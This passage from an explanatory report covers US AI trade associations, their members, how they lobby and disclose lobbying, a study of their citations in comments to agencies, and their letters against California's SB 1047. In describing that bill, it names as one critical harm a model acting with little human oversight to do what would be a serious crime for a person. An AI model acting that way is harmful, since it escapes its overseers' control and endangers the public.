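# How AI industry trade associations have positioned themselves on safety legislation

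## Who speaks for the AI industry, and what do safety bills ask of it?

Trade associations are membership bodies that companies fund to represent their shared interests to government. In the United States, more than a dozen represent companies that build, sell or supply artificial intelligence, and since 2024 they have taken positions on AI safety bills in Congress and the state legislatures. The bills mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Legislators usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, often more than 10^26 operations. The bills impose duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

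Frontier safety is only one part of AI legislation. AI bills appeared in virtually every state in 2025, according to *State Legislation*, a page from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). TechNet, a network of technology executives, sorts the bills it tracks under deepfakes, disclosure, task forces, government use and risk mitigation. The same trade association staff often respond to bills about catastrophic risk and bills about AI in health insurance.

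### The associations and their members

The chambers of commerce have the widest membership. *US Chamber of Commerce*, a profile by the climate news site DeSmog, quotes the national Chamber's claim to represent more than 3 million businesses. Its directors come from companies such as Phillips 66 (oil), Bristol Myers Squibb (drugs) and PenFed (banking), so AI laws will affect many of its members as users of AI rather than as developers. The California Chamber of Commerce represents businesses in the state where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

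Seven associations represent technology companies in general. One of them, TechNet, claims 100 member companies and a 50-state advocacy programme in *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck by its director for Texas and the South. Companies that have joined in recent years include Anthropic (according to TechNet's announcement), OpenAI, Scale AI, Cohere, the chipmaker TSMC and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Executives from Google and Amazon sat on TechNet's executive council in 2025.

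The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) works mainly in Washington. Its senior vice president, Mike Flynn, told a Senate committee that it represents 80 companies, from chip designers to "leading frontier AI labs" (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among them, and Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) adds Amazon and Apple.

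CCIA, which dates from 1972, lobbies in Washington, the states, Brussels and London, and goes to court. Google, Amazon and Apple have seats on its board, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives*. NetChoice litigates more readily. The suits described in its *About Us* include those against Maine, Maryland, Florida and Texas, and Maine repealed its law after NetChoice won an injunction. NetChoice named Meta and YouTube as members in the *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), which it filed with CCIA and Chamber of Progress.

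Chamber of Progress calls itself centre-left and has Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The last two associations in the group are the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA).

The other associations are more specialised. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents companies that sell software to other companies. BSA (2026) listed 44 members in a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and IBM, but not Anthropic, Google, Amazon or Meta. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents chip companies, and SEMI represents the makers of chipmaking equipment and materials. Both care most about trade. Flynn cites SIA's figure that about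 three-quarters of American semiconductor sales in 2023 were abroad. SIA, ITI and the U.S. Chamber work together through USITO (2026), a body for technology companies doing business in China. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) represents investors in start-ups.

The AI Alliance promotes open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. IBM and Meta launched it with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including universities. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent.

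| Association | AI companies among its members or directors | Source and date | Main arenas |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Cohere, Scale AI, CoreWeave | TechNet, 2025 council list and joining announcements | State legislatures, Congress |
| ITI | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon, Apple | Axios, September 2026; Reuters, March 2026 | Congress, federal agencies |
| CCIA | Google, Amazon, Apple | CCIA, board page | Congress, states, EU, UK, courts |
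| NetChoice | Meta, Google (through YouTube) | CCIA, joint brief of October 2023 | State legislatures, courts |
| Chamber of Progress | Google, Amazon, Apple, Andreessen Horowitz | Bloomberg Government, August 2025 | State legislatures |
| BSA | OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, IBM, Databricks | BSA, July 2026 | Congress, states, EU, Asia |
| AI Alliance | IBM, Meta, AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, Stability AI | Founding members at launch | Open-source policy |

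Google appears in five of these seven rows and Amazon in four. A letter signed by five associations may therefore reflect one company's view five times, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how widely the industry shares an opinion.

### How an association reaches a position

A trade association's board usually holds formal authority. DeSmog quotes the U.S. Chamber as saying that its directors "determine the U.S. Chamber's policy positions". BSA's board seats go to companies' senior lawyers. When five software companies joined in late 2025, BSA (2025) announced that the legal chiefs of four of them would join the board.

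Staff do most of the work. The association's staff usually draft a letter, send it to a committee of members' policy staff, and revise it until the objections stop. General statements of principle can take much longer. BSA spent a year working with its members on a framework for managing bias in AI, which it released in 2021.

Once such principles exist, staff can judge a new bill against them without debating the principles again. TechNet publishes a set for state legislation every year. The 2025 set would limit restrictions on AI to specific uses that present "a clearly demonstrated risk of unacceptable harm". A bill about deepfakes can meet that test much more easily than a frontier safety bill, because deepfakes already have victims, while frontier safety bills try to prevent disasters that have not happened yet.

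Drafting by committee tends to produce text that no large member objects to, but only up to a point. ITI called its opposition to three chip-export bills in September 2026 a "broad consensus position" of its membership, Axios reported, although Anthropic supported all three bills and quit the association over them. ITI evidently does not require unanimity for consensus, and one frontier developer could not block a position that chipmakers and other large members wanted.

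Leaving in this way is unusual, if climate policy is a guide. *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (Meager, 2024) described companies that kept their memberships while their associations moved away from them on the Inflation Reduction Act and on climate disclosure rules. An association covers dozens of subjects, and a company that disagrees on one may still value the help on the rest.

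Chamber of Progress's corporate partners have neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over them, according to the group's description of itself in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*. PYMNTS reported at the group's launch that no partner company had a board seat either. This gives its staff more freedom than BSA's staff have, but they are still not independent of the industry, because a partner that dislikes the results can stop paying.

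Membership in a trade association gives companies help with lobbying and a way to oppose bills without being named. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) explained that as companies grow and Congress takes up issues that affect them, they look to an association for support and for help defeating bills they oppose. A frontier developer that opposes a safety bill under its own name invites suspicion that it has something to hide, while an association can send the same objections without naming any company. When the AI Alliance argued for a veto of SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill for large models, it signed only as "The AI Alliance".

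Trade associations can also give cover to a company that is in trouble with the government. In March 2026, when the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ITI sent a letter of concern that, as Reuters noted, did not name Anthropic. ITI's members included Amazon and Nvidia, which had invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI, which competed with it. In both cases, outsiders could not tell which members had asked for the letter and which had merely allowed it, so an association's position is weak evidence of any single member's views.

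Associations also sign joint letters. The lead association writes the text and collects the others' signatures. CCIA's *White Papers* page includes a CCIA-led coalition letter on a Hawaii bill and a TechNet-led one on a California bill.

### From support to a veto request

Lobbyists use a fairly settled vocabulary for where they stand on a bill, and the differences matter when one reads the record.

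Trade associations most often support bills that fund research or set voluntary standards. CCIA (2026) backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to promote AI guidelines and standards across federal agencies and encourage partnerships between government and AI companies.

A neutral position means that the association will not work against the bill, even if it does not fully approve of it. Associations often become neutral after the bill's author removes what their members disliked most. TechNet was "ultimately neutral" on Texas's HB 149, which prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, but still had unresolved comments about the bill's clarity.

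An "oppose unless amended" position opens a negotiation. The association lists the changes that would end its opposition, and the bill's author decides whether having fewer opponents is worth weakening or narrowing the bill. An association that opposes a bill outright offers no such terms, although it can still leave the author something to salvage. In testimony against Connecticut's SB 5, for example, NetChoice (2026) recommended that legislators pass the bill's educational provisions separately and drop the mandates.

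Asking for a veto is the last step, after a bill has passed. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill, in June 2025 over the opposition of NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, another industry group. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that by November tech groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it. A governor decides alone and by a deadline, and can often negotiate changes to a bill in exchange for signing it.

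### Think tanks, political committees and the Frontier Model Forum

Lists of a bill's supporters often mix trade associations with other kinds of organisation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names 25 supporters of a proposal by Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman. They include the associations TechNet, ITI, NetChoice, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber, but also Meta and Microsoft, campaign groups such as Americans for Tax Reform, and Carnegie Mellon University. The committee's similar *List of Supporting Organizations* includes two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute, as well as ITI and CTA.

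A think tank publishes research under its own name and does not formally represent companies, but it may get money from the same companies that fund trade associations, or from the associations themselves. *Our Supporters*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ITI and CTA among donors of more than $10,000. ITI's chief executive also sits on ITIF's board, according to his speaker biography, Nasscom US CEO Forum's *Jason Oxman*. An ITIF paper that agrees with an ITI letter is therefore not wholly independent support for it, though these ties don't show that ITIF's findings are wrong. Political spending committees, some of them funded by AI companies and investors, instead try to change who wins elections.

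The Frontier Model Forum is harder to classify. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Fortune (2023) described it as a "trade organization" that would help craft regulations. It has the tax status of a business league, 501(c)(6), and is funded by members' fees. Yet the Forum's *Our mission* states that it "does not engage in lobbying".

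The Frontier Model Forum's main work is technical. It publishes guidance on how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to write a safety framework, a developer's account of how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had revenue of about $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

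The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five sets of comments to federal bodies since September 2024 and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Federal lobbying law exempts committee testimony and replies to a public call for comments, so the Forum's statement that it does not lobby can be accurate. But several of its directors head policy at their companies, and its papers cover safety frameworks, outside assessments and incident reporting, which legislators are also writing laws about. If a statute requires developers to follow industry best practice, the Forum will have helped define it.

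### What the bills require

The legal duties at issue here are alignment-related requirements, which are meant to keep an AI system under control and behaving as intended. Bills combine them differently, but the main types recur.

- Safety framework: write, and usually publish, an account of how the company manages severe risks, and then follow it.
- Testing: check a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, before releasing it.
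- Third-party audit: let an outside body check whether the company follows its framework or the law.
- Incident reporting: tell a public authority about serious safety failures within a set time.
- Shutdown capability: keep the means to switch off a model and the copies under the company's control.
- Model security: guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against theft.
- Whistleblower protection: refrain from punishing employees who report serious risks.
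- Duty of care: take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, or face legal liability.

The requirements in safety bills differ considerably in how much they burden a company. A developer that already has a safety framework loses little if a law requires it to publish one. An audit requirement subjects that framework to review by someone the company does not control, and a duty of care lets a court decide afterwards whether the company's precautions were good enough.

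Bills also differ in whom they cover. Several frontier laws put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which is a handful of companies. Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law on risky uses of AI, put duties on developers and also on deployers, the businesses that use AI systems built by others. Such a law covers the banks, hospitals and employers that belong to the chambers of commerce. This broader coverage helps explain why BSA, most of whose members build products for business customers, asks legislators to match each duty to a company's role.

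The last question is which government sets the rules. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, comes in two forms. Suppose California gives developers 3 days to report a serious incident, another state gives them 30, and Congress then sets a limit of 15. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum standard, so the 30-day state must shorten its deadline and California keeps its stricter one. Under ceiling preemption, states may not go beyond the federal standard, so California's 3-day rule no longer applies and developers everywhere have 15 days.

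BSA wants a national standard that would in effect be a ceiling, displacing corresponding state duties on both the development and the use of AI. Only Congress can reliably provide one. NetChoice (2026) argued to the Federal Trade Commission in July that the agency's non-binding guidance could not replace preemption by statute.

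## What do lobbying disclosures, testimony and public comments reveal?

Federal law requires trade associations that lobby Congress to report that lobbying every quarter. The reports show which bills an association worked on, but not what it wanted to happen to them. Testimony and public comments contain the arguments that the association is willing to make publicly.

### What the reports contain

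Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations with their own lobbyists report what they spent on lobbying each quarter, and lobbying firms report what each client paid them. Both round the sum to the nearest $10,000. They also fill in a page for each broad issue area they lobbied on, using a fixed list of codes such as TAX and DEF (defence). On each page they describe the specific issues, usually with bill numbers, and list the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted and the lobbyists involved.

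Lobbyists do not have to disclose whether they supported or opposed a bill, how much they spent on it, or which officials they met. Nobody reports whether the lobbying persuaded anyone.

Adding an organisation's lobbying total to the fees reported by the outside firms it hired counts those fees twice, because the organisation's total should already include them. In the first quarter of 2024, for example, the firm Tiber Creek Group reported earning $50,000 from ITI, according to ProPublica, and ITI's own total should include that amount. Organisations may also choose between the Act's definition of lobbying and definitions in the tax code, which include some lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public. Two associations with the same total may therefore have done different amounts of federal lobbying.

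States have their own disclosure systems. In California, organisations that employ lobbyists report every quarter to the Secretary of State. They list the bills they lobbied on, the agencies they lobbied and what they paid, but they don't divide the spending by bill or give their positions. The legislature's committee analyses usually list a bill's registered supporters and opponents, so a reader can often find an organisation's position there. In New York, lobbyists report every two months and their clients twice a year. The reports name the bills and offices lobbied, along with the lobbyists' pay and expenses.

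Wisconsin requires more detailed lobbying disclosures, in which registrants report their hours and the percentage of their effort spent on each bill. The state's *TechNet* page lists a bill on images depicting nudity among the association's lobbying interests.

### ITI's report for the second quarter of 2026

ITI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which its counsel signed on 17 July, covers April to June. The first page gives a single total for all of ITI's federal lobbying that quarter. The next fourteen pages cover subjects as different as immigration and commercial space, but the report doesn't break down the total by subject, so ITI's spending on AI cannot be worked out from it.

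Lobbying disclosures have no issue code for AI, so ITI put the subject under two general codes, consumer issues (CSP) and science (SCI), and on both pages described it only as "Issues related to artificial intelligence". AI also comes up elsewhere in the report, where ITI disclosed lobbying on two AI education bills, the energy use of AI, government purchases of AI, and trade.

The trade page of ITI's lobbying report is the most specific, naming fifteen bills, including the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act. The page shows that ITI lobbied on all of them, but lobbying reports don't disclose whether a group supports or opposes a bill. The public learned of ITI's opposition to three chip-export bills from Axios in September.

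The report is much vaguer on safety legislation. On 4 June, during the quarter, two members of the House published a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal framework for AI, and ITI's chief executive soon praised it. ITI's report does not name the draft or mention preemption. A discussion draft has no bill number, and the report's general phrase about artificial intelligence was enough to cover any lobbying on it. A search of the filings for "preemption" would have missed any such lobbying. ITI also may not have lobbied on the draft at all, since public praise is not lobbying under the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

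For each issue area, ITI listed the parts of government it contacted. On the consumer page, it listed both chambers of Congress and nine executive bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the National Security Council. The entries don't show how or how often ITI contacted each one.

ITI named nine lobbyists, all of whom appear on both the science page and the trade page. Mike Flynn, who testified to the Senate for ITI in 2026, appears on eleven of the fourteen pages. Jonathan Pawlow appears on thirteen and is the only one listed for commercial space. The list shows who worked on AI at some point in the quarter, but not whether they worked on it full time.

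The remaining fields, which matter less here, cover any foreign entity with an interest in the issues, changes to the registration, and lobbyists' convictions for offences such as bribery.

### Totals and headcounts

Most published totals cover lobbying on all issues. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, includes two of the associations and some of their member companies in its analysis, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

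| Organisation | Federal lobbying on all issues, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| TechNet | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | $60,000 |

TechNet spent less than a quarter as much as Anthropic on federal lobbying, and NetChoice spent about 1% as much as Meta. But NetChoice also fights legislation in statehouses and courts across the country, and a federal total can leave out nearly all of that work, so a small total is weak evidence that an association has little influence.

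The U.S. Chamber, by contrast, was among the ten biggest federal lobbying spenders of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, but it lobbies on almost everything that affects business. Eight large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, together spent $71 million lobbying on all issues that year, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories*.

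Eleven companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying from January to June 2026, up 10% from $38 million in the same months of 2025, according to Issue One. The subtitle of its analysis mistakenly gives the period as April to June. This can't be right because Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already put the first quarter at about $20 million. In the third quarter, Meta again spent the most of any large technology company, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

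Different groups can report different lobbying totals for the same companies. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter. That was 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside firms reported. Growth rates from a single source are more reliable than comparisons between sources.

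The largest spending totals are also the least precise. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's Lobbying Web* (2026) reaches $1.3 billion since 2020 by adding the spending of seven technology companies to that of the trade groups, think tanks and coalitions they fund. This method counts an association's lobbying on tariffs or immigration as Big Tech spending.

Spending on AI lobbying can only be estimated, because lobbying firms report one fee per client for all subjects. Firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). That figure leaves out the salaries of lobbyists whom companies and associations employ directly.

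In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI issues at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. They searched House disclosure data for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres, and 90% of the lobbyists they found had mentioned AI itself. When they counted each lobbyist once for every client, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total.

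The U.S. Chamber had 91 of these lobbyists, more than any other client. ITI had 45 and the National Venture Capital Association had 31. ITI's own report for spring 2026 listed nine people. Outside firms probably account for much of the difference, because the count of 45 includes every lobbyist who worked for ITI during the year.

Tanglis and O'Grady note that these people lobby on many issues besides AI. Pawlow would count as an AI lobbyist by their method, although he also covered space, taxes and broadband. Some of the growth may also come from relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone who had done technology lobbying had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. But a keyword search also misses lobbyists who describe their work in other terms, such as those for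 data centres who write only "energy infrastructure". The count is good evidence that AI has spread through Washington lobbying, but it doesn't measure how much time or money anyone spent on it.

### Testimony and public comments

Testimony reveals the positions that lobbying reports leave out. When Flynn testified, he had to set out ITI's views in writing, and senators could question him about them. But committees choose their witnesses and subjects, so an association may never have to publicly explain its view of a particular clause.

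Anyone can send comments to a federal agency. An agency that proposes a rule must invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also request comments when they are only gathering information. These comments give researchers a large body of text in which associations, companies and their critics answer the same questions.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington used these comments to study who supplies regulators with evidence. They wanted to test concerns about "information capture", in which companies gain control over an agency's decisions by sending it large amounts of complex technical material.

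The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for AI-related terms. From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets (the files for a proposed rule or a request for information) that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response. These dockets came from 10 agencies and contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as supplementary attachments and copies from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments.

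The researchers first marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract citations from every comment, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. On the hand-marked comments, about 80% of the model's extractions were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites, using fixed rules where they could. They sorted the rest with another model, Claude Opus 5, and by hand.

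Longer comments contain more citations, so a simple count would favour whoever writes most. The researchers therefore used a regression that adjusted for comment length and for organisations and dockets with unusually many citations. Individual businesses were the baseline, so a ratio of 2 means twice as many citations as a business would include in a comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
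|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

\* No reliable difference from businesses: the 95% confidence interval includes 1.

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a trade association comment had between six and seven. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of association to business citations is 1.33 to 2.08, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Associations also cited more legal sources, with an interval of 2.07 to 5.36. For research articles the interval is 0.73 to 1.77, so associations might cite somewhat fewer than businesses or somewhat more.

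The ratio of 3.33 for legal sources is large, but businesses cited so few that tripling the number still gives a typical association less than one legal citation per comment. Another version of this regression in the appendix lists 26 dockets instead of 40, and its coefficients put the ratio nearer to 3.1. The finding holds in both versions, but the ratio is not precise to two decimal places.

Tran and colleagues see a division of labour in which companies rely on websites and their own experience, while their associations make the case in the legal and regulatory terms that agencies use. This fits how associations work, since their staff include lawyers who follow statutes across many agencies, and competing members can all sign a legal objection. One company's research is harder for them all to endorse. Associations also seldom cited their own research, which accounted for only 7 of their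 443 research citations, compared with 117 of 748 for businesses.

Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators. Information capture requires companies to overwhelm an agency with technical evidence, and businesses supplied less evidence than any other kind of organisation. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. The researchers also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argued that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having captured the regulator. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

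Tran and colleagues note that the industry has large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. They also criticise companies that call for "evidence-based" policy but cite little evidence themselves.

The researchers did not examine why a commenter cited a source, so a citation that attacks a paper counts the same as one that relies on it. More than half of all citations were to websites, which may include both technical reports on company sites and marketing posts. The researchers do not know what most of these websites contained. Many of the dockets have not led to regulation, so the researchers could not test whether citations changed anything.

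The result for associations should also be read with caution because the category covers trade groups and coalitions from every industry that commented on AI, not just those that represent AI companies. In addition, the method treats each comment as a separate contribution, even when one company helped shape several of them.

### Access that the totals leave out

Companies and associations can also influence lawmakers in ways that do not count as lobbying, such as election spending. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political committees and non-profit groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Time with congressional staff, who draft bills and advise members on how to vote, can cost much less.

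In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a non-profit affiliate of ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the programme included tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The guests included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and an aide to Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican. The legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force, also went.

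Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft of the Great American AI Act four days after the aides came home. The draft ran to 269 pages, so most of it must have been written before the trip, and Shaw does not show that anyone changed a clause because of what they heard in Austin. The trip is stronger evidence of access than of influence. ITI wants federal law to override state AI laws, and its affiliate and members had three days with aides who would handle a bill to do that.

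Trips like this are legal, and congressional offices disclose them separately from lobbying reports. ITI's lobbying report for the quarter does not mention the Austin trip. House rules generally limit sponsors that employ lobbyists to one-day events, which may be why an affiliate sponsored this one. ITI had also paid for congressional travel under its own name in earlier years, according to LegiStorm's profile *Information Technology Industry Council*, which lists the trips separately from ITI's lobbying.

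## Why did the associations oppose California's SB 1047?

The associations that fought California's SB 1047 gave their reasons in a long series of letters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. Legislators amended it ten times, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, before both chambers passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

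The bill went through so many versions that an objection that was fair in March could be out of date by September. Some of the letters contained objections to wording that legislators had already deleted.

### What the final bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power, and fine-tuned (further trained) versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No model had reached the $100 million threshold when the Assembly voted, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but could change the dollar amounts only to adjust for inflation.

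The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a person
- other harms of comparable severity.

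Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

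Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

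The bill also applied to companies that ran large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the computers the customer was using.

The whistleblower provisions barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the state about violations or unreasonable risks. They also protected contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and required developers to have an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

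The attorney general could sue over violations and seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

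### How the amendments changed it

The Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of the bill in June. Wiener accepted another large set of changes on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the August changes. The table compares the committee's June text with the final bill.

| Provision | June 2024 | Final text |
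|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement, with no new criminal liability |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
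| Fine-tuned models | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations | Must also have cost more than $10 million to fine-tune |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |
| Outside audit | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers, but some made it harder. Developers would have had to publish their protocols, which critics and competitors could then read, and audits would have started two years earlier.

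### The letters

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote first, complaining in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok".

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) followed on 26 March with a coalition letter, which CCIA (2024), SIIA, TechNet and four other groups signed. It contains most of the arguments the associations used over the next six months. The coalition's 8 May letter, which SIIA (2024) published, opens in almost the same words.

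By the committee hearing on 18 June, 19 organisations had registered opposition, according to the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). They included the Flasher Barricade Association and a fuel retailers' group, neither of which was likely to have members training frontier models. BSA took the milder position of "oppose unless amended".

The opposition grew in August as the bill approached its final votes. NVCA (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August. On 22 August, a week after Wiener announced the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress and six other groups made the same request in a letter on 28 August, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). SIIA (2024) and CTA sent a letter on 30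 August.

After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 co-signers, including CCIA, TechNet and NVCA, requested a veto on 6 September. NVCA (2024) sent its own request six days later.

Not all AI companies agreed with these letters. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

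### Could developers foresee every misuse?

The associations argued that a developer cannot know what other people will do with its model. SIIA and CTA wrote that the bill would force developers "to anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused". CalChamber compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around the engine.

This objection was strong in March, when the bill required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. They had to do so before training, when there was no model to test. The CalChamber coalition called this a "catch-22" that would prevent anyone from training frontier models.

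That complaint was overstated, at least by June, because the determination had become a way to earn an exemption. A developer that could not qualify could still train its model under the bill's safety duties. But the privacy committee's analysis quoted the complaint and also described the timing as confusing, and the committee removed the exemption. The associations won this point completely when the August amendments required developers to specify tests before release instead of before training.

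NVCA's August letter quoted the "reasonably exclude" standard as if it were still in the bill. Much of the letter repeats the March coalition letter almost word for word, which probably explains the mistake.

The final text required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, and applied that duty only to critical harms. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols. Calvin explains that a developer would not be responsible if a criminal could have built the dangerous model just as easily without the developer's help. CalChamber still told Newsom in September that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability", which is hard to reconcile with a standard of reasonable care.

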